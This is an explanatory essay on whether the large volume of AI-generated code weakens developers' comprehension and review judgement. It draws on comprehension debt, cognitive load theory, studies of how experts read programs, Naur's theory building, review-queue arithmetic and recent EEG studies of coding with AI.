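# Does the volume of AI-generated code harm developers' understanding and judgement?

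## What is the worry about AI output arriving too fast to absorb?

AI coding tools write software from instructions in ordinary language, and current ones often produce code faster than a person can read it. The developers who use them are still responsible for the result. Programmers and researchers disagree about whether the volume of generated code weakens developers' understanding of their own software, and with it their ability to tell good work from bad.

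Suppose the owner of an online shop wants customers to be able to split a payment between two cards. A developer asks a coding agent, an AI system that plans a change, edits the files and runs the code itself, to add the feature. Half an hour later the agent submits six hundred lines of new code across a dozen files, with a fluent summary of what it changed and why. The feature works when the developer tries it, but the developer wrote none of the code and must now decide whether to approve it.

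The shop's codebase is all the source code that makes the shop run. The agent's six hundred lines arrive as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that somebody checks before merging it into the codebase. If a person other than the author does the check, it is called a code review, and it is meant to find defects and spread knowledge of the code through the team. A test is a small program that runs part of the software and checks that the result is as expected. Passing tests show only that the code does what somebody thought to check, and much goes unchecked. Osmani (2026) points out in *Comprehension Debt* that nobody writes a test to check that an item doesn't turn transparent while a user drags it across the screen.

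In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, software engineer Addy Osmani described an agent building a feature he had been putting off for days. The tests passed, he skimmed the code and merged it, and three days later he could not explain how it worked. A developer in the Office of the CTO at Google Cloud described a larger case, in which a pull request had taken days to produce and was too long for any single reviewer to grasp in full.

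Developers have always had to read code they did not write, but with an AI agent they can now make a working change to it before anyone understands it. A programmer working unaided has to understand unfamiliar code first, because otherwise the change will not work. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, describes this as a control gate built into the old way of working. Developers with agents also spend less of their day writing code and more of it directing and checking. Osmani notes that senior engineers used to review code faster than juniors could write it, whereas a junior with an agent can now generate code faster than a senior can audit it.

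AI generates a large amount of code, though nobody has a good figure for the whole industry. Google's chief executive said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous fall, with engineers approving it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). The toolmaker JetBrains surveyed over 15,000 professional developers (*How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?*, 2026), and the overall AI-generated share was 47%, according to Cross's *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code* (2026). On the code-hosting site GitHub, agents started more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026 (Rojas, *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, 2026). None of these figures measures how much code goes unread, because engineers may check a generated file line by line or approve it with little scrutiny.

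### From technical debt to comprehension debt

Most of the argument uses financial vocabulary that predates AI coding. In *The WyCash Portfolio Management System*, an account of building investment software, Cunningham (1992) compared shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team pays it back promptly with a rewrite, and every minute spent on code that is not quite right counts as interest. In the transcript of a 2009 video, *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham explains that the trouble on WyCash came when the programmers had learned something about their subject that the program did not yet reflect. Many programmers misunderstood the metaphor and took "technical debt" to mean code written badly on purpose, to be tidied later.

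In Cunningham's original debt metaphor, a team comes to understand more than its code reflects, and repays the debt by reorganising the code to match. The present worry is that code arrives faster than developers can understand it. Reorganising the code does not obviously help with that, since an agent can reorganise a messy program overnight and leave its owners knowing less about it than they did the day before. Cunningham saw part of this problem in 1992. Each member of his small team kept at least a general knowledge of about four megabytes of source code, and he warned that "excess quantities" of immature code make a program "unmasterable" and push programmers into extreme specialisation.

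Sources disagree about who first called the newer problem "comprehension debt". AI-Assisted Software Development's *Comprehension Debt* credits Arvid Kahl. The blogger alexcloudstar, in *AI-Generated Code Is Creating a Technical Debt Crisis Nobody Is Auditing*, credits Osmani in early 2026, which cannot be right, because Osmani's own January post credits Jeremy Twei. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits a blog post by Jason Gorman dated 30 September 2025. That date has some independent support, since jduncan (2025) quoted Gorman's definition on 4 November 2025. The same jduncan post quotes a Hugging Face article that used the phrase for something slightly different, building systems that one lacks the skill to maintain. Gorman's is the earliest dated use among these candidates, though someone may well have used the phrase before him,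 as the metaphor is an obvious one.

Definitions of the debt differ, which affects what counts as harm. Gorman says it arises when teams produce code faster than they can understand it. Osmani defines it as the gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human genuinely understands. Ahmad, who analysed 621 diary entries by 207 students on a software project, defines it as the gap between what a team knows about its codebase and what it needs to understand to maintain and modify it. Under Osmani's definition, nearly every large system already had a lot of this debt before AI, and each unread line adds more, but a thousand lines that nobody will ever touch again may add almost nothing under Ahmad's.

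Ahmad's definition is the more useful of the two because it ties comprehension debt to the risk of changing code unsafely. The debt is the gap between what a person or team understands about its code and what it needs to understand to change the code safely. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026) argues that a learner who delegates heavily can stay nearly free of this debt by checking, explaining and maintaining the results, while one opaque but critical component can create a lot of it. The volume of generated code may therefore cause comprehension debt, but counting generated lines does not measure it.

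Writers also disagree about whether developers take on the debt knowingly. The developers in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) knowingly postponed understanding because the code ran and they wanted to keep moving. Osmani thinks the debt mostly builds up without anyone deciding to let it, through hundreds of reviews in which the code looked fine and another pull request was waiting. This difference matters for Haldar's objection, in *Cognitive Debt and the Future of Programming*, that the word "debt" is loaded, since people take out mortgages deliberately and are better off for it. The objection seems right about a startup that knows what it has skipped and may throw the product away in six months, but it has less force when developers don't know they are taking on debt.

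### Storey's three debts

According to *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), Kosmyna and colleagues introduced a rival term, cognitive debt, in a study of brain activity during essay writing. On 8 October 2025, Willison (2025) posted a passage that applied the term to coding with language models and included the complaint that reviewers had become the first layer of quality control instead of one of the last. Margaret-Anne Storey, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria, took up the term in a widely read blog post in February 2026 and said it was already gaining traction.

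The post draws on Peter Naur, who argued in 1985 that a program consists of both its source text and a theory in its developers' minds of what the program does, how it carries out their intentions and how they could change it. Storey had watched a student team lose that theory. By the seventh or eighth week of a course, the team could not make simple changes without breaking something unexpected. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked it through with them, nobody could say why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

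Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, turned this into a model with three layers. Technical debt is the problems in the code that make it hard to change. Cognitive debt is the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time. Intent debt is the lack of documents, specifications and tests that record the goals, constraints and reasons behind the system. Each kind of debt adds to the others. Without recorded reasons, a newcomer cannot form an accurate picture of the system, and people with a poor picture make poor implementation decisions, which make the code harder to understand. Storey's central claim about AI is that it may reduce technical debt, through automated clean-up and test writing, while the other two grow. The student team illustrates the claim but is weak evidence for it, since it is one team, observed by its teacher, with no comparison group.

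Storey also co-wrote the paper with the broadest definition, *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026). It reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by practitioners, and defines cognitive debt as the accumulated gap between the understanding available "to an individual or team" and the understanding that present or future work requires. This is very close to comprehension debt as defined above. The review found practitioners using "comprehension debt" for an individual's gap and a separate notion for a team's, but Ahmad uses the term for a team's gap, so cognitive debt and comprehension debt are not clearly distinct.

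| Term | Where the debt sits | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Technical debt (Cunningham) | The code | A design that matches what the team now knows |
| Comprehension debt (Ahmad) | The team | Knowledge the team needs to maintain and modify its code |
| Cognitive debt (Storey) | The team, over time | Shared mental models of how the system works |
| Cognitive debt (Tavantzis and colleagues) | A person or a team | Understanding that present or future work requires |
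| Individual cognitive debt (Oertel and colleagues) | One person, for one task | Enough comprehension to do that task |
| Intent debt (Storey) | Documents, specifications, tests | Recorded goals, constraints and reasons |

Storey and Tavantzis and colleagues both say that this problem is not entirely new. Developers have long pasted in answers from websites and built on libraries they did not fully understand, and no one person ever understood the whole of a large system. Both sources argue that the gap between code and developers' understanding of it can now grow faster, and that working code can hide it.

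### Four different harms

People who complain about the volume of AI output may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

Overload happens during the work, when more information arrives than a person can process in the time available and their decisions get worse. To show it, a researcher would give comparable developers different amounts of code in the same time and find that those with more code made worse choices or missed more faults. Reports of exhaustion suggest overload but don't prove it, because a tired developer can still make good decisions. Overload should also ease when developers have less code to handle, which makes it the most reversible of the four.

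A developer may instead feel comfortable but come away with a weak understanding of the code they have just produced. Testing this requires comparing code people wrote with code they generated. Oertel and colleagues planted small faults, such as a reversed condition or a count that is off by one, in code participants had written, code they had produced with AI, and code they had never seen. They then recorded how many faults each person found and how quickly. The unseen code provides a baseline, because if people find faults no better in their own generated code than in unseen code, then producing it taught them nothing they could use.

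The worry about slower learning of unfamiliar technology concerns knowledge that developers can use in later work. This differs from understanding particular code, since someone can know a programming language thoroughly without knowing what a given file does, or know what the file does without knowing the language well. A test of this learning therefore has to use a new problem and take the AI away. Two groups can learn the same unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code), one of them with AI help, and then both answer questions or solve tasks without AI. If developers could still use the assistant during the test, their scores would reflect its abilities as well as their own.

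Reviewers can also become less thorough, which harms colleagues and users as well. The best evidence of this would be reviewers missing a larger share of known faults as the volume rises, or more faults getting past review into released software. A rise in pull requests that human reviewers approve without a written comment is more ambiguous, because clean code gives them little to write about. More output also doesn't have to mean less scrutiny. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found across 718 firms that agents led to longer reviews with more comments, which suggests a backlog rather than careless approval.

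The harms can cause one another. An overloaded developer skims a change, remembers little of it, and reviews a colleague's edits to the same files less well the next month. But each step needs its own evidence. A finding that students learn a library more slowly with AI is weak evidence that senior engineers are missing faults.

### What would count as damaged judgement

Expert judgement in software consists of detecting what is wrong with code, predicting what a change will do, and recognising the limits of one's own knowledge. Each of these abilities can fail separately. Detection depends on knowledge. Ahmad's students turned to AI because they lacked knowledge of the subject, and for the same reason they could not spot its mistakes. Prediction fails when a team member makes a change expecting one result and sees another, which is one of Storey's warning signs. Recognising the limits of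 one's knowledge may be the easiest ability to lose without noticing. Storey cites work by Shaw and Nave, which found that people who adopted AI answers with minimal scrutiny became more confident even when the AI was wrong.

The list does not include writing code from memory. Osmani observes that people can still review code competently after losing the ability to write it from scratch, but only up to a threshold, beyond which they merely rubber-stamp it. Finding that threshold requires empirical evidence, and a developer who has forgotten some syntax may not have crossed it.

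The definition also separates a lack of time from a loss of ability. A good reviewer who has one hour to check four thousand lines will miss faults. If the same reviewer finds them when given two days, the reviewer's judgement is intact and the problem was the schedule, however bad the consequences for users. Overload and thin review can both result from a lack of time. Weak understanding and slow learning are problems of ability, because a developer who no longer has a working picture of the system, or never learned the technology, may still miss the faults when given two days.

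## Why might too much code overwhelm a skilled reader?

How much code a reviewer can judge depends on memory as well as time. To check the split-payment feature, the developer has to keep in mind all at once which card the shop charges first, what happens if the second charge fails, and whether code in another file depends on every order having one payment. People hold the facts they are currently thinking about in working memory, which is very small. The psychologist George Miller put its capacity at about seven items. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* describes Nelson Cowan's later estimate of about four chunks as more nuanced. A chunk is a meaningful group of items, such as the digits 911. According to *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, the figure fell to about three chunks when Chen and Cowan stopped people from silently rehearsing lists of words, whether each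 chunk was a single word or a well-learned pair.

### Cognitive load

Nobody could read a program using only the three or four slots of working memory. Cognitive load theory, which the educational psychologist John Sweller and others have developed since the 1980s, explains how people manage. Sweller, van Merrienboer and Paas (2019), in *Cognitive Architecture and Instructional Design*, argue that the limits of working memory apply only to new information and effectively disappear for organised knowledge retrieved from long-term memory. A fluent reader of English takes in the word "characteristics" as one element, while a beginner has to work out how a row of separate marks fits together.

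The theory divides cognitive load, the demand a task places on working memory, by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the number of elements a person must consider together, so it depends on the person's knowledge as well as the material. Sweller and colleagues call measures of complexity that ignore this knowledge "largely useless", so six hundred lines should not be treated as a fixed amount of load. The same pull request could be easy for the engineer who built the shop's payment system and too much for a colleague who joined last week.

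Extraneous load comes from how material is presented. It rises when readers have to combine sources that make no sense alone, such as a geometry diagram and the solution steps printed beside it. It also rises when two sources repeat each other. Chandler and Sweller found that learners did better with a diagram of blood flow alone than with the diagram and text describing the same flow, because it takes effort to discover that the text adds nothing. Developers probably face the load of combining sources when they piece together one behaviour from an agent's summary, a dozen files and a page of test results, and the load of repetition when a summary restates obvious code.

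Germane load is the working memory that people devote to the material itself. In 1998, cognitive load theory treated it as a third kind of load, which rose by as much as extraneous load fell. The total should then have stayed the same, but many experiments found that it dropped. Sweller and colleagues now treat germane load as a share of existing capacity that shifts from distractions to the task.

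Explanations can burden readers who already know the material. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, reviewed experiments in which guidance that helped beginners stopped helping, or did harm, as learners came to know more. An explanation saves a beginner from searching blindly for an answer, but someone who already knows the material has to reconcile it with their own knowledge, which uses up working memory. A paragraph on every function should therefore help a newcomer understand a code change but hinder a senior engineer who knows the file.

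That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because the "experts" in this research are often very different from senior engineers. Kalyuga counts as an expert anyone who performs fluently in a narrow class of tasks, including a preschool child who is good at folding paper. *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012) describes an experiment with 93 students learning statistical data analysis, in which some became "experts" by reading an introductory text with added examples and illustrations. The reversal appeared when students had to apply their knowledge to something new, but not when they had to remember it. A senior engineer is also a beginner in any part of the system they have never seen, so an explanation should help them there.

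The wider theory has a similar gap, because it concerns learning, and Sweller and colleagues distinguish it from models of mental workload on the job. Many of its classic experiments never measured load. Researchers predicted that a teaching method would reduce load, and counted it as support for the theory when students learned more. But more recent work suggests that mental effort depletes working memory, which recovers with rest. If so, reviewers would probably read their tenth pull request of the day less well than their first, even if the two were equally hard.

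### How experts read programs

Expert programmers store common patterns of code in long-term memory, much as chess masters store board positions. *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (Soloway and Ehrlich, 1984) proposed that experts know "plans", which are generic fragments of code for common jobs, and "rules of discourse", which are the conventions for combining plans into programs. In the plan for a running total, for example, the program sets a total to zero, then reads and adds numbers until it reaches a stopping value. One convention is that a variable (a named place where a program keeps a value) should have a name that reflects its function. An expert who sees a variable called "total" set to zero above a loop can treat the code for the running total as one chunk.

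Experts can arrive at that chunk in two ways. In bottom-up reading, they combine individual lines into larger units until they see what the code does. In top-down reading, they start with an idea of what the code does and look for the parts it should contain. Certain features, which researchers call beacons, bring a particular plan to mind. In *Expert Programming Knowledge*, Détienne describes asking experienced programmers to read programs one instruction at a time and say what they expected next. A whole-number variable named "I" was enough to make them expect a counter and a loop, and when the program set it to 1, they expected a later line that added 1 to it.

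Soloway and Ehrlich tested what happens when code breaks these expectations. They wrote two versions of each program, one that followed the usual plans and conventions and one that did not. They then deleted a line and asked programmers to supply the one that best completed the program, without telling them what the program was for. Détienne reports that experts did better than novices and both groups did better on the conventional versions, but the experts' performance dropped more on the unconventional ones. *Object-Oriented Program Comprehension* gives the usual explanation, that such code doesn't bring to mind the plans that experienced readers rely on. Shneiderman had found something similar in 1976, when experts remembered programs better than novices did but lost that advantage when he scrambled the order of the lines.

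Most worryingly, experts who made mistakes tended to fill the gap from memory with the conventional line, even when the rest of the program called for a different one. Expertise involves more than plans, though. Détienne reports that experts sort programs by the structure of their steps as well as by their purpose.

AI-written code should be fairly easy for these readers to follow, because language models produce likely sequences of text and so much of their code should follow common conventions. That familiarity becomes a hazard if the code is wrong. Suppose the new payment feature adds up the two card charges in a loop, but starts the total at the delivery fee, which the first charge already includes. The name, the loop and the addition all fit the running-total plan, so an expert reading top-down may assume that the total starts at zero, as it should. Spinellis argues that reviewers can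 often catch a colleague's mistake because they think differently, but that they have less to notice in code a model wrote to look plausible. This is an argument, not a measurement, but it fits the experts' mistakes in the 1984 experiment.

Volume makes the hazard worse, as does haste. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on the mental effort of reading code with AI, cites earlier research in which short pieces of code encouraged line-by-line reading and longer ones encouraged top-down reading. Letovsky and Soloway (1986) observed that programmers under pressure to change a program quickly often form only a local, partial understanding of it. A reviewer with six hundred lines to read in an hour will probably read much of the code by expectation, which is a sensible way to learn what it is meant to do but can miss details such as the delivery fee.

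### Naur's theory and the memory of having written something

A reader who recognises patterns in code can tell what it does, but seldom why its makers chose to do it that way. *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985) illustrates this with two groups of programmers. Group A had written a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. Group B had the annotated source code, full documentation, written discussions of the design, and access to group A for advice. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's simplicity and ignored facilities described at length in the documentation. Members of group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over the new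 compiler without group A's help. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it ineffective.

Naur concluded that no document could convey group A's theory of the program, the understanding that let its members see how a new request resembled something the program already did. He thought people acquired such a theory by working on the program alongside those who already had it. His other example was a group of fault-finders who had worked full time for several years on a system of about 200,000 lines and could not think of any further documentation that would help them.

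A developer who approves an agent's pull request has the code and a description of it, as Naur's group B did, but cannot consult the original programmers in group A. The approval may go well, but on Naur's account the trouble should come at the next modification, when several changes would work and only someone with a theory of the program could tell which one fits the design. Volume matters because building that theory takes time, and each merged change adds to the code it must cover.

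Naur offers little evidence, though, only a few cases from his own experience or from people who were there. He also overstates his conclusion. He calls it "strictly impossible" to re-establish a program's theory from documentation alone, then allows that an attempt would be costly and might produce a theory different from the original, which sounds like an ordinary description of taking over an old codebase. He preferred to throw the old code away and let the new team solve the problem afresh. An agent can now rewrite the code with little effort from the team, but Naur expected the team to build a theory by solving the problem, and a team that hands the rewrite to an agent doesn't do that. It is less clear whether a developer could question an agent as group B questioned group A. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture the similarities a programmer has to recognise, but a language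 model does not work from a list of rules, so his argument does not settle the question.

Another reason to expect developers to know generated code less well is the generation effect, in which people often remember what they produced themselves better than what they read. Sweller and colleagues describe experiments in which students learned mathematical definitions better by producing the answer than by seeing it. But with complex mathematical problems, students learned more from a worked solution than from solving the problem themselves. This may be because working towards a goal by conventional problem solving can take up the processing capacity that learning needs, as Sweller's *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) proposes. As learners gain knowledge, solving problems again becomes the better way to learn.

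So a skilled developer working on a familiar kind of problem should remember code better if they wrote it themselves. A developer who lacks the knowledge to solve a problem might learn more from an agent's solution than from hours of struggling, provided they study it. Sweller and colleagues warn that learners often just scan worked examples. In 1987 van Merriënboer and Krammer proposed that introductory programming courses address this by giving students incomplete programs, which they cannot finish correctly without understanding the code provided.

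### Overload and the review queue

Martin Eppler and Jeanne Mengis reviewed the research on information overload in 2004 and described the relation between information and the quality of decisions as an inverted U. More information improves decisions up to a point, after which overload makes them worse. For the split-payment feature, the code, the test results and a short account of the reasons would probably help a reader decide well, but a long narration of every edit would probably cause overload. The peak depends on the reader, the task and the time available, so the curve can't be used to set a maximum number of lines.

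The curve describes one decision, but a reviewer faces a stream of them. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, shows how a stream can overwhelm a reviewer even when each item is manageable. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose one reviewer can clear an average of 10 pull requests a day, and that both the arrival times and the time each review takes vary at random.

In the simplest queue model, a new pull request waits for those ahead of it to be reviewed, then for its own review. If a review takes a tenth of a day on average and L is the average number of pull requests already in the system, the average time from submission to decision is T = (L + 1)/10 days. L also equals the average number of arrivals per day multiplied by T. Substituting that for L gives T = 1/(10 − arrivals).

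| Arrivals per day | Average time to a decision | Average number in the system |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 days | 1 |
| 8 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9 | 1 day | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 days | 99 |
| 10 | No stable average | Grows without limit |

Raising arrivals from 8 to 9.5 a day adds less than a fifth to the work but quadruples the delay. The reviewer still has idle hours on quiet days, but can't save them for busy ones. At 12 arrivals a day, random variation hardly matters, and the backlog grows by about two every day. A real team would differ from this example in many ways. Agents can also make pull requests larger as well as more frequent, so that more arrive each day and the reviewer can finish fewer than 10.

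If the agents keep up their pace, the team can add reviewers, read less of each pull request, or stop reading some of them. At 9.5 arrivals a day, adding a second, equally fast reviewer to the queue cuts the average turnaround from two eight-hour days to about an hour. But the second reviewer has to know the system well enough to judge changes to it, and Naur's example of the compiler groups suggests that this knowledge takes a long time to gain. If the two reviewers split a hard change, coordinating also takes effort.

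Reading less is much easier. A reviewer who spends only about 9% less time on each pull request can clear 11 a day instead of 10, which cuts the average wait at 9.5 arrivals a day from two days to two-thirds of a day. Skimming is therefore most tempting when the queue is nearly full. The wait falls by the same amount whether the reviewer cuts wasted effort or stops checking what happens when the second card fails.

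Letting one pull request in five through without human review would cut arrivals from 9.5 to 7.6 and the average wait to about 0.4 days. This carries little risk if the team can tell which fifth is safe, but that is harder for a team that understands its code poorly. The computer scientist Martin Monperrus expects overloaded reviewers to end up rubber-stamping code, because a model generates in seconds the few hundred lines that a careful developer writes in a day. He may be right about teams that still require human approval for everything as the volume climbs, but the arithmetic does not make rubber-stamping inevitable for a team that hires more reviewers or slows its agents down.

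### The supervisor's lost practice

Reviewers with no backlog would still face a problem that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she observed that engineers automate a job because a machine does it better than a person, then ask a person to check the machine and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than usual because something has already gone wrong, but manual skills deteriorate without use, and people retrieve knowledge less efficiently when they seldom need it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's commentary, applies her paper to people who supervise AI agents.

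Operators also needed a current picture of the plant, including their own predictions and decisions about it, which took time to form. Some arrived fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A developer forms a similar picture of the code during a week of writing a feature, but a reviewer who opens the finished pull request starts without it. Bainbridge concluded that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods and work at a rate that they can follow, even if this is technically less efficient. An agent that edits a dozen files in half an hour works too fast for a reviewer to follow.

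Bainbridge's account applies only partly to software. She was often describing processes that keep moving while the operator thinks, whereas a pull request can wait. She also cited studies showing that, after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens, but reading code is more active than that. Her point about lost practice applies better. A developer who reviews all day and seldom writes or debugs gets less of the use and feedback that, in Bainbridge's account, build working knowledge. Unlike overload, this loss would take time to reverse after the volume of code dropped.

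### How AI could lighten the load

The theories also suggest that AI explanations can sometimes reduce the load on skilled readers. If explanations burden experts on familiar code, they should help the same people with an obscure file that nobody has touched for years, because an agent's explanation can replace a long search. *Providing Information About Implemented Algorithms Improves Program Comprehension* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which telling readers about the algorithms in the code improved their understanding. An algorithm is a defined procedure for solving a problem, such as sorting a list, and its name lets a reader who knows the procedure treat many lines as one chunk. An AI tool can supply these names on request, though a wrong name would make the reader look for the wrong plan.

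Handing routine work to an agent could also leave more attention for the difficult parts. Bainbridge describes flight-simulator research by Ephrath and Young in which people performed a single control task better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit. In another study, pilots reported that with the autopilot they planned more deeply during emergencies in the aircraft and less deeply during abnormal conditions outside it. In other cases, computer assistance made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer's. A developer who rereads every line of an agent's routine code is in much the same position as those operators.

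Whether AI help benefits a developer also depends on how the team uses the time it saves. If an agent writes routine code that would have taken an hour, a reviewer could spend an extra hour checking the payment logic, or the team could use that hour to add three more pull requests to the queue.

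## Does working with AI lower the mental effort of programming?

Developers who use AI tend to say it makes programming less mentally demanding, but measurements taken while they work are mixed. AI seems to save effort when it writes code that people would otherwise write themselves, at least on small exercises, but it seems to add effort when people use it to help them read code. Professionals also rate the tasks they do with AI as more demanding than those they do without it, probably in part because they use AI on harder tasks.

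### How researchers measure mental effort

Most research on cognitive load relies on questionnaires. With the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people finish a task and then rate its mental, physical and time demands, their effort, their frustration and how well they did. Questionnaires are cheap and let people report their experience directly. But people answer from memory and use the scales differently, so two developers who found a task equally demanding may rate it 12 and 8 out of 20. They also can't report effort they didn't notice.

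The detection-response task, which comes from research on distracted drivers, measures mental effort as it happens. A small motor on the person's arm or shoulder vibrates every three to five seconds, and the person presses a button when they feel it. The more attention the main task takes up, the slower they press. However, reaction times don't show whether a programmer is slow because they are thinking hard about the code or because they are switching between two windows.

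Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. When people use their working memory heavily, theta waves tend to strengthen at the front of the head while faster alpha waves weaken further back, so researchers use the ratio of theta to alpha to estimate mental load. The signal is faint, and blinks and head movements disturb it. Headsets that people can wear while programming are also noisier than laboratory equipment.

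Wristbands that record pulse, sweating and skin temperature are easier to wear all day, but these signals also change when somebody climbs the stairs or has an argument. *Beyond Productivity* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and colleagues, 2026) tested wristbands on 21 developers at the software company SAP. After the researchers accounted for the kind of task, its length and whether the developer used AI, ten of the eleven wristband measures had no detectable value in explaining how demanding the developer found the task. Variation in skin temperature helped, but only slightly.

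These differences between measures may be one reason the literature is inconsistent. *The Impact of LLM-Assistants on Software Developer Productivity* (2025), a systematic review, found that the reported effects of AI on cognitive load varied between studies. It attributed the variation partly to how researchers measured load and partly to differences in expertise, tasks and tools.

### Reading code with AI and writing code with AI

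White and colleagues gave the vibration test to 20 students as they read Java code. Each student studied six pieces of code, each about 30, 45 or 70 lines long. For half of the pieces, Google's chatbot Gemini was open on a second screen, and the students could ask it whatever they liked. After a few minutes they lost access to Gemini and answered four multiple-choice questions about the code, which they could still see.

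Students took 11.2% longer to press a button in response to the vibration when they had Gemini. The gap was 12.7% while they read and 6.93% in the later quiz, when nobody had AI. White and colleagues left out the moments when students were typing, because typing a question to a chatbot can also delay a button press.

They attribute the extra effort to having to understand the code and manage the AI at the same time. Most students used Gemini's explanations as a guide and checked them against the code. About a quarter mostly relied on the explanations instead of the code, and one student complained of missing vital information as a result. White and colleagues suggest that the extra effort continued into the quiz because students who used AI had built a weaker mental model of what the code does.

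The quiz scores neither support that explanation nor rule it out. Students averaged 3.22 out of 4 with AI and 3.23 without it, and about half of the quizzes had perfect scores, so the questions were too easy to reveal much. White and colleagues accept that higher load can also reflect deeper engagement. A student who compares an explanation with the code line by line is working harder, perhaps for good reason. The slower reactions therefore show that load was higher, but not that it was high enough to make decisions worse.

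The students' ratings of workload and difficulty did not differ significantly with and without AI. White and colleagues conclude that students misjudged their effort, but this goes further than the data allow. The researchers could compare about 8,000 button presses but only six sets of ratings from each student. The students also gave those ratings after the quiz, which they always took without AI, so a modest difference in how hard the reading felt could easily have gone undetected.

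The experiment also covers only part of what a developer does with AI. Gemini explained code that it had not written, so it couldn't save the students the effort of writing code. Half of the students rarely or never used language models, and they used Gemini in a separate browser, which probably demands more switching than a chatbot built into a code editor. The volume of code made little difference, as AI slowed reactions by 8.9% on the shortest pieces and 9.5% on the longest. But even the longest was only about 70 lines, much shorter than the six-hundred-line pull request from the online shop.

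By contrast, in an experiment where AI did write code, an EEG index of mental load was lower overall when students used ChatGPT. Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026), in *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, asked 60 computer science students in Italy and Denmark to build two small Java programs from diagrams. The students had 20 minutes for each program, one with ChatGPT beside the editor and one without it.

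The effect was small and not very consistent. When Burelli and colleagues looked at each task separately, the EEG difference appeared only in the first. In the second, students blinked more often with ChatGPT, which the researchers also interpret as lower load, because people blink less when they concentrate on a screen. The difference in blinking was no longer significant once the analysis allowed AI's effect to vary with the students' level of education. Measures of heart activity and sweating, taken only from the 34 students in Italy, showed no difference.

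The two experiments are compatible because AI changed the work in different ways. Burelli's students had ChatGPT write some of their code, whereas White's students read the same code with or without Gemini, which gave them extra text to read. A developer who reviews an agent's pull request both saves the effort of writing the code and spends effort checking it. Burelli's students also had to check what ChatGPT wrote, but their programs were small enough to finish in 20 minutes. Checking could easily take more effort in a large codebase, where each change has to fit code that the developer has never read.

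### Does an agent save more effort than a chatbot?

*The Vibe Paradox* (Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues, 2026) found higher mental load when students programmed with an agent than with a chatbot, even though an agent takes over more of the work. The study recorded EEG from 11 students, who each worked for two 20-minute sessions. In one session, they used GitHub Copilot Chat, which answers questions and proposes changes that the user can apply. In the other, they used Cursor, a code editor whose agent edits the files itself.

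Each student spent one session on their own project and the other on an unfamiliar web application for speedgolf. Five students used the agent on their own project and Copilot Chat on the unfamiliar one, and the other six did the reverse. The table gives the median load in each combination and the number of students with usable EEG. Zero is the student's level at rest. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of about 0.69 means the theta-alpha ratio is twice its resting level.

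| Project | Copilot Chat | Cursor agent |
|---|---|---|
| Student's own | 0.67 (6 students) | 0.94 (3 students) |
| Unfamiliar | 0.25 (5 students) | 0.49 (6 students) |

The gap in mental effort between the agent and Copilot Chat was widest when students wrote prompts and when they looked at the running app. Students tended to write more detailed prompts for the agent because they were handing over whole changes and had to specify what they wanted. Reading code took only slightly more effort with the agent than with Copilot Chat.

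Students also read the code less often with the agent. Schutz and colleagues looked at what each student checked between one prompt and the next. On their own projects, students read code in 73% of these cycles with Copilot Chat and 29% with the agent. On the unfamiliar project, they read code in 62% of cycles with Copilot Chat and 34% with the agent. They opened the running app more often with the agent, in 83% of cycles compared with 47% with Copilot Chat. In the online shop, this would mean trying a split payment and seeing it go through without reading the code that handles a failure of the second card.

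The change in checking is better supported than the EEG results. Schutz and colleagues compared how often each student read code while using each tool, and the difference was large and statistically significant despite the small sample. They did not run significance tests on the EEG results because only three students had usable recordings from working with the agent on their own project.

Each row of the table also compares different people, because no student used both tools on the same kind of project. The six students who used Copilot Chat on their own project had lower load with the agent, 0.49 against 0.67, but they had also switched to the unfamiliar project. The other group used the agent on their own project, and their load rose from 0.25 with Copilot Chat to 0.94 with the agent. If the effects of tool and project simply add together, using the agent raised the index by about 0.26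 and working on one's own project raised it by about 0.44, so the project would matter more than the tool. Schutz and colleagues suggest that people try harder when the software is their own.

Besides taking over different amounts of work, the tools ran in different editors and had different default AI models, and students could switch models. The study had no session without AI, so the results can't show whether using an agent is harder than programming unaided. An agent could still save effort overall if it got more done in the same 20 minutes, but students' task performance did not differ significantly between the tools.

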